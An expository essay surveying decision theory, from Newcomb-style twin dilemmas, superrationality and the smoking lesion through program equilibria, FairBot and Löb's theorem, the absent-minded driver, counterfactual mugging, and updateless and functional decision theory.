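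The argument makes it hard to answer the two problems differently, though it does not settle what to do in either. Someone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. Lewis himself would have taken the thousand in both problems. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, give the usual causal reason. A player's defection may be bad news about what her partner will do, but it does not cause the partner to defect, and she would still have scored less by cooperating. They report that most decision theorists reject evidential reasoning, although psychologists find that people do expect others to act as they do.

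Lewis's argument is weaker evidence than it seems that decision theory is difficult because of other agents. It replaces an exotic predictor with a fellow prisoner, but his goals and reasoning matter only because they make him a good indicator of the other prisoner's choice. Anything else that indicated her choice, and on which the million depended, would create the same conflict between EDT and CDT.

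### Superrationality and the fallacy of the twins

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took the opposite view in a 1983 column for *Scientific American*. He called players "superrational" if each takes into account that all the others are superrational too. He argued that if a symmetrical problem has a correct answer, such players will all find it, so they can rule out any result in which they choose differently. They do better if they all cooperate than if they all defect, so he concluded that cooperating is the correct answer.

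Hofstadter tried this on twenty friends. Each sent in a single choice, which he matched against those of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector matched with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. If everyone had cooperated, each would have made 19 × $3 = $57, and if everyone had defected, each would have made $19. Six of the friends cooperated and fourteen defected. Each defector made 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43, and each cooperator made 5 × $3 = $15.

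Superrational players do not always have to perform the same act. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a rich eccentric writes to twenty people and offers a billion dollars to whoever replies, provided that exactly one of them does. Hofstadter's solution was for each person to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if it landed on one particular number. The chance of exactly one reply is then 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. The players all follow the same procedure, but their acts can differ because their dice can land differently. Later writers use a similar idea when they evaluate policies or decision procedures instead of single acts.

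The economist Ken Binmore called the argument for cooperation "the fallacy of the twins" and discussed it at length in his 1994 book *Playing Fair*. He agreed that two rational players in identical positions will do the same thing, but denied that this gives each of them a choice between joint cooperation and joint defection. If defecting is rational, the reason to expect the players to match is that both are rational and will therefore defect. A player who cooperates instead is acting irrationally, so she no longer has that reason to expect a match, and her partner, who is still rational, will defect. The expectation that rational players will match therefore can't be used to work out what rational players do, because it already depends on the answer.

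Binmore also considered players whose choices really cannot differ. He thought such players together make a single choice, so they are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because players in a Prisoner's Dilemma choose independently.

Binmore's objection is convincing for Hofstadter's friends. They were alike in many ways but split six to fourteen, so no single choice was being made for all twenty. The objection is less useful to an agent who faces an exact copy. She can agree that the game deserves another name and still want to know whether to cooperate. If the two choices cannot differ, cooperating is better because each player gets 4 points instead of 1. Some players fall between these cases because their choices tend to match but don't have to. The objection shows that rationality alone does not make their choices match, but it does not settle how a player should treat statistical evidence that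 they do.

Gold and Colman discuss a different way for two players to make one choice. In team reasoning, a player asks "What should we do?" and then does her part. They introduce it with the game Hi-Lo, in which two players each name H or L. Each gets 2 points if both name H, 1 point if both name L and nothing if they differ. Nearly everyone names H. Standard game theory cannot explain why, because naming H is best only for a player who expects her partner to name it, and his best choice likewise depends on what he expects her to name.

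A player can't break the circle by giving each of her partner's options a probability of 50%. H would then be worth 1 and L 0.5, so she would name H. But if this were the rational way to reason, her partner would know that she was going to name H and would be certain to name it too, so the 50% would be wrong. Gold and Colman conclude that she can't treat him as she would treat the weather, since he responds to what he expects of her. Hi-Lo is difficult even though neither player can gain from the other's loss and the table is quick to read. This counts in favour of the view that other agents cause the difficulty.

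Team reasoners solve Hi-Lo easily, because (H, H) is best for the pair. They also cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because in the table used earlier the players' joint score is 8 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. On the economist Michael Bacharach's account, a team reasoner could therefore cooperate even with someone she is sure will defect, and get nothing for herself. On the economist Robert Sugden's account, she first needs some assurance that her partner is reasoning in the same way. Neither thinks that rationality obliges anyone to reason as a member of a team. Gold and Colman doubt that such an obligation can be derived from the pursuit of given goals, because one first has to say whose goals they are. They think a moral argument is more promising. So team reasoning supplies the single choice that Binmore could not find in Hofstadter's argument, but only for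 people who already think of themselves as a team.

### The smoking lesion

Nozick's 1969 paper already contained a case with no predictor and no second player. A man knows that his father was one of two men. One of them carried a gene that inclines people towards an academic life and died of an inherited disease, which the son will develop if that man was his father. The son is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and slightly prefers graduate school. Choosing it would be evidence that he will get the disease. Nozick thought it would be absurd to play baseball to avoid that evidence.

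The smoking lesion later became the standard example. It is the earlier case of the gene that causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, often told with a lesion instead of the gene. EDT seems to recommend abstaining and CDT recommends smoking, even though nobody else is involved.

The tickle defence is an attempt to show that EDT recommends smoking too. The "tickle" is the urge that the gene produces. Imagine 1,600 people, half of whom feel the urge. Most people act in line with their urges, but some smoke for other reasons and some resist. The numbers who get cancer might be as follows:

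| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| **Feel the urge** | 630 of 720 | 70 of 80 |
| **Do not feel it** | 10 of 80 | 90 of 720 |
| **Everyone** | 640 of 800 | 160 of 800 |

The bottom row gives the cancer rates used earlier, 80% for smokers and 20% for abstainers. But in each of the other rows, smokers and abstainers have the same rate, which is 87.5% for people who feel the urge and 12.5% for people who don't. Smoking is correlated with cancer in the population only because it is correlated with the urge.

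An agent who notices that she feels the urge should use the top row, where her probability of cancer is 87.5% whether or not she smokes. If smoking adds 1 and cancer subtracts 10, as before, smoking is worth 1 − 8.75 = −7.75 and abstaining is worth −8.75. EDT now agrees with CDT that she should smoke, because she learned of her high risk when she noticed the urge, and abstaining would give her no further evidence about it.

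The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this defence most fully in a 1982 book. He argued that when an act and an outcome have a common cause, that cause can influence a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what these are, the act gives her no further evidence about the cause. The argument also covers some versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor interviewed the agent yesterday and based the forecast on the beliefs and desires she expressed. If she remembers the interview and knows how such forecasts are made, she already has the evidence that her choice would provide, so if she follows EDT she will take both boxes. The defence works less easily when the predictor simulates her entire deliberation, or when she faces an exact copy of herself. Before she decides, she cannot work out what the copy will do from what she knows about herself, unless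 she can also work out what she will do.

In 1981 Lewis objected that this defence helps only agents who know what they want, and that a theory of rational choice should also apply to people who are unsure. The bottom row of the table applies to a person who cannot tell whether she feels the urge, and EDT still advises her to abstain. The gene might also work in a way she could not notice beforehand, for instance by weakening her resolve at the moment of choice. Resisting would then be evidence that she does not carry the gene, even after she has taken her urges into account.

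Too much self-knowledge causes a different problem. EDT compares the probability of cancer given that she smokes with the probability given that she abstains. If she is already certain that she will smoke, abstaining has probability zero, and the second probability is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero. The tickle defence therefore needs an agent who knows her motives well but does not yet know what she will do.

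So whether EDT and CDT can differ without a second agent depends on how well the agent knows herself. Imperfect self-knowledge is a cognitive limit, but a different kind from the pi ticket buyer's, because more computing power would not reveal an urge she had failed to notice. A full account of her own brain might reveal it, but then she could perhaps also calculate what she was about to do.

### Programs that read each other

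Game theorists found a way to link the players' choices without asking what an act is evidence for. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz built on work from the 1980s in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his setup, each player submits a program, each program receives the other's text as input, and the programs play a single round. The mathematician Andrew Critch explains in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

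The simplest cooperative example is a program that compares the other player's program with its own text, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 4 points each. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable, although it is not a Nash equilibrium of the game the programs play.

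This result is consistent with CDT. The player's choice of text causes the other program's output, because that program reads the text. She does not have to regard her choice as evidence about anything, and the players may be strangers with nothing in common. Cooperation is possible because each player has committed herself to a text and let the other see it.

Critch points out that this equilibrium is very fragile. If one player adds a comment that has no effect on how the program runs, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Two people who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on every character beforehand, and if they could do that, they might not need the programs.

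Another difficulty is that there are too many equilibria. Tennenholtz showed that suitable programs can support any achievable pair of average payoffs in which both players get at least what they could guarantee for themselves, which is 1 point in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One program could cooperate every time and the other only half the time, provided both texts are exactly as prescribed. The players would average 2 points and 4.5 points, and the player with 2 would still lose by changing her program. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who works on such games, said on the podcast AXRP that more opportunities for good equilibria often mean more equilibria, which tends to make things harder. He also suggested that organisations with published rules and predictable members, such as the US Congress, are a little like programs with partly readable text.

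### Cooperation by proof

A less fragile program would respond to what the other program does, not how it is worded. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues studied programs like this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which grew out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Their main example, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and otherwise defects.

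When FairBot meets FairBot, each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove that the first will, and so on without end. Both programs could fail to find a proof and defect, or both could find one and cooperate, and either outcome would fit their instructions. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 determines which occurs.

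Take a formal system that is strong enough to reason about its own proofs, such as ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "the system can prove P". Löb's theorem is that

if the system can prove □P → P, then it can prove P.

A consistent system cannot in general prove that whatever it can prove is true, even though we expect this, and so the condition seems as though it should always hold. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway.

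The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P". Kurt Gödel introduced techniques for writing such a sentence in arithmetic. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, since it can check the proof. From L and the provability of L it can derive P. So if L is provable, P is provable, and the system can carry out this argument itself. By the theorem's condition, if P is provable then P is true. The system can therefore prove "if L is provable, then P". That sentence is L, so the system has proved L. It can then prove that L is provable, and from that it derives P.

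Now let two programs, F and G, both follow FairBot's rule, though their texts may look quite different. Let A be "F cooperates with G" and B be "G cooperates with F". The argument for cooperation has four steps:

1. From the text of the programs, the system can prove □B → A and □A → B.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, it follows that B and A are both true. So the system can prove □(A and B) → (A and B).
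4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B".

B has a proof, so F finds it and cooperates. G likewise finds a proof of A and cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the argument for two identical FairBots and shows that the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so a player who faces FairBot cannot get 5 points. The most she can get is 4, by cooperating.

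FairBot passes up points when it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, since it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, to exploit such partners. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

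### Shorter proofs and simulations

In this form FairBot needs unlimited computation. Before defecting, it must establish that no proof exists, which it cannot do by checking possible proofs one at a time because there are infinitely many. Critch's paper is about a version that can run, which checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none works.

Löb's argument does not automatically carry over to proofs limited to k characters. It repeatedly moves from "there is a proof" to "there is a proof that there is a proof", and each move takes more characters, so the proof that each program needs might always be slightly too long. One program also cannot prove what the other will do by following its search line by line, because a record of that search would be much longer than k.

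Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that allows for this. In his version, the statement P and the limit on proof length both depend on a number k. The conclusion holds for every k above some threshold if the limit grows faster than the logarithm of k, with some allowance for how much the system lengthens a proof when it verifies one. The logarithm appears because a proof about k has to include k, which takes about log k digits to write. FairBot's limit is k itself, which grows far faster than its logarithm, so two bounded FairBots cooperate as long as both of their limits are large enough. They do so because each program finds a fairly short general argument about the searches before its own search ends.

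What counts as "large enough" depends on the proof system, and the search may be too slow to be practical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, far too many for a program to try them all. The theorem shows that limited agents can cooperate this way in principle, but a practical program would need a good method of finding the proof.

Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in a 2019 paper called *Robust Program Equilibrium*. If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, every simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a probability ε of being the last, so the chain ends after 1/ε levels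 on average, or 20 if ε is 5%. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so both original programs cooperate.

The other player has no reason to submit anything else if ε is small. Suppose her program cooperates with probability p. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and with the payoffs used earlier her average score is

1 + 4ε + (3 − 4ε)p.

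As long as ε is below 0.75, this rises with p and reaches its maximum of 4 when she always cooperates. An unconditional defector gets 1 + 4ε, or 1.2 if ε is 5%. Oesterheld's program therefore loses a little to defectors, unlike FairBot, but it needs no proofs. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), the two kinds of program also cooperate with each other, so the players need not agree in advance on which to use.

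These results assume that computation doesn't reduce the players' payoffs. If it does, a player who faces FairBot can submit a program that always cooperates. She still gets 4 points and avoids the deduction for the search. But then her partner can defect without being punished, so cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, just as in Rubinstein's repeated games.

### Agents that predict their own actions

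Few agents can read each other's programs, and an agent who notices that it resembles another player may not know how far the resemblance goes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents who learn about this from experience. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a prior over hypotheses about its environment, revises it after each observation, and treats its own behaviour as something separate that it controls. In the paper's model, each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour. The agent is therefore uncertain about what it will do, and it revises its beliefs after its own acts as well as after its observations.

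To evaluate an act, the agent supposes that it has just seen itself perform that act, which raises the probability of universes in which it does so. It then chooses the act with the best expected result. The method is EDT applied to a sequence of choices. Some agents in the paper plan their whole future this way, while others plan only a few steps and use a forecast of their own behaviour for the rest.

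Meulemans and colleagues show how such agents could come to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round, so the threat of later punishment gives them no reason to cooperate. They are identical but do not know it. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same pool as its own.

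At first both defect. Every round in which they do the same thing is evidence for the copy hypothesis, because copies always match and independent players match only by luck. Write m for the probability that a policy drawn from the pool would have defected in every round so far. The odds in favour of a copy are then α to (1 − α)m. With these payoffs an agent gains 1 point by defecting and 2 points if the other cooperates, so it should cooperate once it thinks a copy more likely than not. This happens when

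α > m / (1 + m).

Suppose α is 10%, and m is 17% after three rounds and 11% after four. The threshold is then about 14.5% after three rounds and 9.9% after four. α first exceeds it after four rounds, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. But m never falls below the share of the pool that always defects. If that share is 5% and α is 4%, α never reaches the threshold, and both agents defect forever. Two identical agents can therefore end up with 2 points a round or with 1, depending on a prior they started with.

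The paper includes an argument for a high α. A universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, and simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. This is a reason to take the copy hypothesis seriously, but one could object that the argument applies to any partner, however different he turns out to be, so the agent has to rely on later evidence to correct the weight it gives that hypothesis.

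Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for these agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. An embedded equilibrium, which is meant to be objective, adds a rule called a dependency distribution that specifies what the other agents would do if one agent departed from its usual behaviour. If the others would not change their behaviour under this rule, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If copies would depart together, mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once is also an equilibrium.

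The rule is necessary because of the division by zero that also affected EDT. If both agents are certain to cooperate, the probability that one cooperates given that the other defects is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define it by starting from beliefs that leave a small chance of joint defection and letting that chance shrink to zero. An agent with these beliefs expects that if it defects, the other will too, so it would get 1 instead of 2 and has no reason to defect. But one could also start from a small chance that each agent defects independently. An agent considering defection would then expect the other to cooperate, and would expect to gain a point by defecting. Both sets of beliefs fit everything the agents will ever observe, since neither defects. The formal theory shows exactly where EDT and CDT diverge, but whoever applies it still has to choose the rule, which in the paper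 comes from an "external designer" or a natural process such as shared descent.

Meulemans and colleagues defend their use of EDT. They accept that CDT is correct for an agent outside the system it acts on, because its acts intervene on that system. But an agent inside the world is part of what it is predicting, and they think it artificial to treat its acts as interventions. They also say they chose EDT partly because it can lead to cooperation. A causal theorist could reply that a good outcome for a pair of copies does not show that either chose rationally, which is what two-boxers say about the one-boxers' million.

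The two theories become harder to tell apart when the agents also have to learn how their rewards arise. An ordinary Bayesian agent can then consider the hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does. If it gives this hypothesis enough weight, it learns to cooperate at the same threshold as before, although it is wrong about why its partner cooperates. An observer could not distinguish it from an agent that treats its choice as evidence about a copy.

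The same setting allows much worse results. An agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a universe with terrible rewards. It therefore never changes, and so never finds out that the belief is false. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, with suitable beliefs of this sort, any combination of fixed policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium. Random exploration could expose such mistakes, but it could also harm the agent permanently.

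Their strongest guarantees also apply only to agents far from anything that could be built. For the agents' predictions to become accurate, each agent has to give some weight from the start to the universe it lives in. That universe contains other agents that are predicting it, so its hypotheses must include agents as complicated as itself. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition by letting the agents consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program could answer. They leave open how much of the theory holds when real systems approximate it. All the agents must also use the same oracle, so their predictions partly agree before they meet.

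## 1997 to 2017: choosing a policy before seeing the situation

A person with a poor memory can be in much the same position as someone who plays against a copy of herself. She may have already made the choice in front of her, or she may be about to face it again, and she cannot tell which. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) turned this into a puzzle with one agent and no predictor.

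### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his late-night drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

If he has to do the same thing at every junction, the best he can do is always drive on and sleep in the motel. He does better if he leaves the choice to chance. Let p be the probability that he drives on at any junction he reaches. To get home he must drive on once and then leave, which has probability p(1 − p), and he ends up in the motel with probability p². The plan is therefore worth

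4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each junction would be worth 1.25.

Now suppose he reaches a junction and thinks again. Under his plan he always comes to the first junction and comes to the second two times in three, so three out of every five visits are to the first. He gives the first junction a probability of 60%. If he is there, driving on with probability p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. On average he expects

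0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p).

This is highest when p is 1/3, at 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. He seems to have a reason to change his plan, although he wants the same things as before and already knew in the bar that he would reach a junction.

The change would make him worse off, because driving on with probability 1/3 at both junctions averages 1 instead of 4/3. The new plan isn't stable either. It raises the probability that he is at the first junction to 75%, and the same calculation then gives 1/2. The revisions stop only at 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

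Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency, because the calculation at the junction contains a mistake. Their argument has two premises, which Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) set out in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*: a driver at one junction can determine only what he does there, and any reasoning that applies at one junction applies equally at the other. The calculation above violated the first premise by letting a driver at the first junction also choose what he would do at the second.

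To correct it, he should take his chance of driving on at the other junction as fixed at 2/3 and ask only what to do now. If he leaves, he gets 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, for an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he drives on from the first junction, he reaches the second and has a 1/3 chance of leaving there, which is worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. If he drives on from the second, he gets 1. The average for driving on is also 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan he made in the bar.

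Piccione and Rubinstein had described this method themselves and did not dispute the arithmetic. In a response to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), they denied that rationality requires the method. They asked why a driver who changes his mind at one junction should treat this as no evidence about what he will do at the next, which will look exactly the same to him. The disagreement resembles the one between CDT and EDT about how to play against a copy. Aumann and colleagues hold the choice at the other junction fixed, as CDT does, while Piccione and Rubinstein think the driver may reasonably expect his choices to change together.

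The repair also finds stable plans, which are not always the best ones. Dai (2009), in a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, pointed out that the repair gives no answer if the driver cannot randomise. If he plans always to drive on, he is equally likely to be at either junction, so leaving is worth 2 and driving on is worth 1. If he plans always to leave, he knows that he is at the first junction, and he could get 4 by driving on once. He wants to abandon whichever plan he adopts, although always driving on is better than always leaving.

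### One mind as a team

The driver's difficulty is that he cannot send a message from the first junction to the second. Piccione and Rubinstein mention J. R. Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the decision-maker is an organisation whose members want the same thing but act at different times and cannot easily communicate. A head office that cannot reach its staff in the field has to give them all the same instruction, so it should choose the one that works best on average. The driver, planning in the bar, does the same for his later selves. Piccione and Rubinstein add that forgetting need not be the cause, since a driver may picture every junction perfectly and still be unable to work out that he is at the seventeenth.

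A forgetful person can also have the coordination problems of a team. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a person makes two moves and has forgotten the first by the time she makes the second. One pair of moves is best and another is inferior, but if she expects to play the inferior pair, she cannot do better by changing either move alone. This is the game Hi-Lo with one person in both roles. Someone with a good memory would carry out the better plan, so the coordination problem here comes from a cognitive limit.

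The comparison with a team has limits. Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to reach the first junction. Their game has an equilibrium with an expected payoff of 2, in which one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the driver could never achieve this, because nothing distinguishes his two selves and so he can't assign them different roles.

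A forgetful person's probabilities can change even when she has no decision to make and nothing surprising has happened. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) imagine a passenger in a car that leaves the road at each of two junctions with probability 1/2. At the start, she thinks the car has a 1/4 chance of reaching the end of the road. At a junction, she thinks the chance is 1/3, because she may already be at the second. Suppose a ticket for $30 pays $100 if the car reaches the end. She should refuse it at the start, where it loses $5 on average, and accept it at a junction, where it gains $3.33. These choices are consistent because a passenger who buys at junctions buys a second ticket whenever the car reaches the second junction, where a ticket is a good bet. Buying at every junction gains her $5 per journey on average. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003)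 likewise concludes that the driver's valuation of his plan changes on the way but that he has no good reason to abandon it. Philosophers still disagree about how to assign probabilities to one's own position in such cases.

Levati and colleagues tested whether people are tempted to depart from their plans, as the puzzle suggests. Participants saw 56 road maps with different payoffs and background colours, and for each map they filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". They did this once as a plan. Later each map came up twice, among so many others that they were unlikely to know whether they had seen it before. In all four versions of the experiment, they chose to exit more often at this stage than they had planned. This shows that people do depart from such plans, but not whether they are right to. The problem also arises outside the laboratory, where the mothers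 of two of the three researchers often can't remember whether they have taken the day's blood-pressure pill.

### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists and philosophers had studied conflicts between a plan and a later choice long before 1997. In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz treated a person as a series of selves, each controlling only what the person does at that moment. He studied people whose preferences change over time, such as someone who resolves to save next year's bonus but prefers to spend it when it arrives. The same conflict can occur when preferences stay fixed, if someone else reacts in advance to what the person will do.

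The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert without money. A driver who is very good at reading people will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him when they arrive. Being left in the desert is worth 0, reaching town is worth 10, and paying subtracts 1. Once she is in town, she gets 9 if she pays and 10 if she doesn't, so she would not pay. The driver can tell this from her face and leaves her behind.

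A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best without asking whether she will carry it out. She sincerely intends to pay, but the driver can tell she will change her mind, so she gets 0. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and picks the best plan she will follow. She knows her promise is worthless, so she looks for a way to bind herself. If she could sign an enforceable contract for a fee of 2, she would sign it, ride to town, pay the driver, and end up with 7. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, so she gets 9 without a contract.

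Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. The usual objection is that a plan made in the desert gives the hitchhiker no reason to hand over money in town, since nothing she does there can put her back in the desert. McClennen answered that resolute people do better by their own standards and don't have to spend anything on contracts. He compared resolution to cooperation among a person's successive selves. The self who pays also benefits, because she ends up with 9 instead of 0. A critic can reply that she already has the ride, so her choice now is between 9 and 10.

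### Counterfactual mugging

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov described a case on LessWrong in which the self who pays gets nothing in return. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The agent learns the rules and is told that the coin has landed tails. The case is called counterfactual mugging because she is asked to pay for the sake of something that could have happened but didn't.

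If the predictor is never wrong, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Before the toss, an agent who only wants money would gladly bind herself to pay. After the toss, an agent who updates gives tails a probability of 1. She can no longer win the $10,000, so she compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses. CDT and EDT both lead to this answer if the agent uses the probabilities she has after seeing the coin.

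McClennen's defence of resolution does not easily extend to this case. The hitchhiker in town was rescued because she was willing to pay, but the agent who sees tails has received nothing. This agent may also have no plan to be resolute about, because she might hear of the game only after the coin has landed. If she should pay, it must be because of a plan she would have made. Replacing the coin with a distant digit of pi makes the case harder, since there was never a time when both results were physically possible.

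### Updateless decision theory

Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on the same forum in 2009. He described the agent as a program, S, which takes an observation as its input and returns an act. The world is a program too, and it may run S, or something that predicts S, in several places. The agent doesn't know which world program is the real one, so it starts with a prior over the candidates. When it receives an observation x, it does the following:

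1. It lists the acts that S could return for x.
2. For each act, it works out how every candidate world would turn out if S returned that act for x.
3. It averages the values of these results, using the prior probabilities.
4. It returns the act with the highest average.

The agent never revises the prior. It uses the observation only to identify which part of its policy it is now deciding. In most ordinary problems, such as the earlier one about the boat and the surveyor, the agent acts as it would if it had updated, because its output for one observation affects only what happens when it makes that observation.

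Counterfactual mugging is different. The agent's output for "tails" also affects what happens on heads, because the predictor relies on it there. The average therefore includes the $10,000, and the agent pays.

Dai also wrote the absent-minded driver as a short world program. The program runs S at the first junction and, if S does not exit, runs it again at the second, with a new random string as input each time. S calculates that exiting for one third of the possible strings gives the highest average payoff, which is 4/3, the same as in the original plan. It does this without calculating which junction it is at. In the discussion below his post, Dai admitted that this was not very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

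In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), a contributor writing as AlephNeil defined UDT more briefly, as choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility before conditioning on any observation. AlephNeil argued that one can replace a predictor's forecast with a decision the agent makes herself, using the same information. In the version of counterfactual mugging without a predictor, the agent chooses "pay" or "refuse" without knowing how the coin has landed. Almost anyone would choose "pay", which gains $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails.

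AlephNeil noticed that, when we judge policies, the absent-minded driver's problem with memory also has the same structure as a version of the hitchhiker's problem with a perceptive stranger. Suppose the hitchhiker gets 0 in the desert, 1 if she reaches town and pays, and 4 if she reaches town and doesn't. If she would pay with probability p, the stranger rescues her with the same probability. Her policy is then worth 4p(1 − p) + p², as in the earlier puzzle. The rescue corresponds to passing the first junction, and not paying corresponds to leaving at the second.

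The equivalence holds only for people who already accept that one should judge policies. The absent-minded driver does not know where he is, but the hitchhiker knows she is in town, and the agent in counterfactual mugging knows the coin landed tails. Someone who thinks a rational choice should take account of everything the agent knows will regard the driver's problem as different from the other two.

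In 2010, Dai corrected a flaw in his first version. Imagine someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks A or B, and both get $10 if they pick differently. The first version calculates the outputs for "1" and "2" separately. Nothing in either calculation favors A or B, so both copies may pick A. The corrected version, UDT1.1, chooses a complete policy, such as "A if numbered 1, B if numbered 2", and each copy carries out its part. Two policies are equally good, but the copies will choose the same one if they break ties by the same rule.

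AlephNeil stressed that UDT is a theory for a single player. It has no special account of how to deal with other players who have their own goals, and treats them as machines whose behaviour the player tries to predict. All its recommendations also depend on the prior, which matters a great deal when agents bargain.

### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented a closely related theory to academic philosophers in their 2017 paper *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent who follows FDT asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best result. In place of the causal theorist's formula, we can write

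EU(A) = Σ P(S, supposing the procedure returns A) × U(A and S).

FDT adds a node to the causal model for the output of the agent's decision procedure. The agent's act depends on that output, and so does any forecast or copy that relies on the same procedure. An FDT agent intervenes on this node, whereas a CDT agent intervenes on the act itself. In Newcomb's problem, supposing that the output is "one box" therefore changes the forecast along with the act. The expected values are the same as under EDT, so the agent takes one box.

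FDT differs from EDT when the correlation does not come from a decision procedure. In the smoking lesion, the gene does not depend on the output of anyone's decision procedure. Supposing that the procedure returns "smoke" therefore does not change the probability of cancer, so the agent smokes. UDT gives the same answer. AlephNeil explained that UDT treats the agent's program as something the agent is free to write, which rules out a gene having already determined part of it. One reader complained that this "seems like cheating" but otherwise approved of the explanation.

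The theories compare as follows in the main cases. The last two rows assume a very reliable predictor. In the last row, a blackmailer threatens only people she thinks will pay.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Smoking lesion** | Smoke | Abstain, unless the tickle defence works | Smoke |
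| **Hitchhiker, once in town** | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | Pay |
| **Blackmail, once threatened** | Pay | Pay | Refuse to pay |

UDT clearly recommends paying in counterfactual mugging. FDT's recommendation depends on whether the agent takes the result of the coin flip as given before it considers its possible outputs, and readers have understood the theory both ways.

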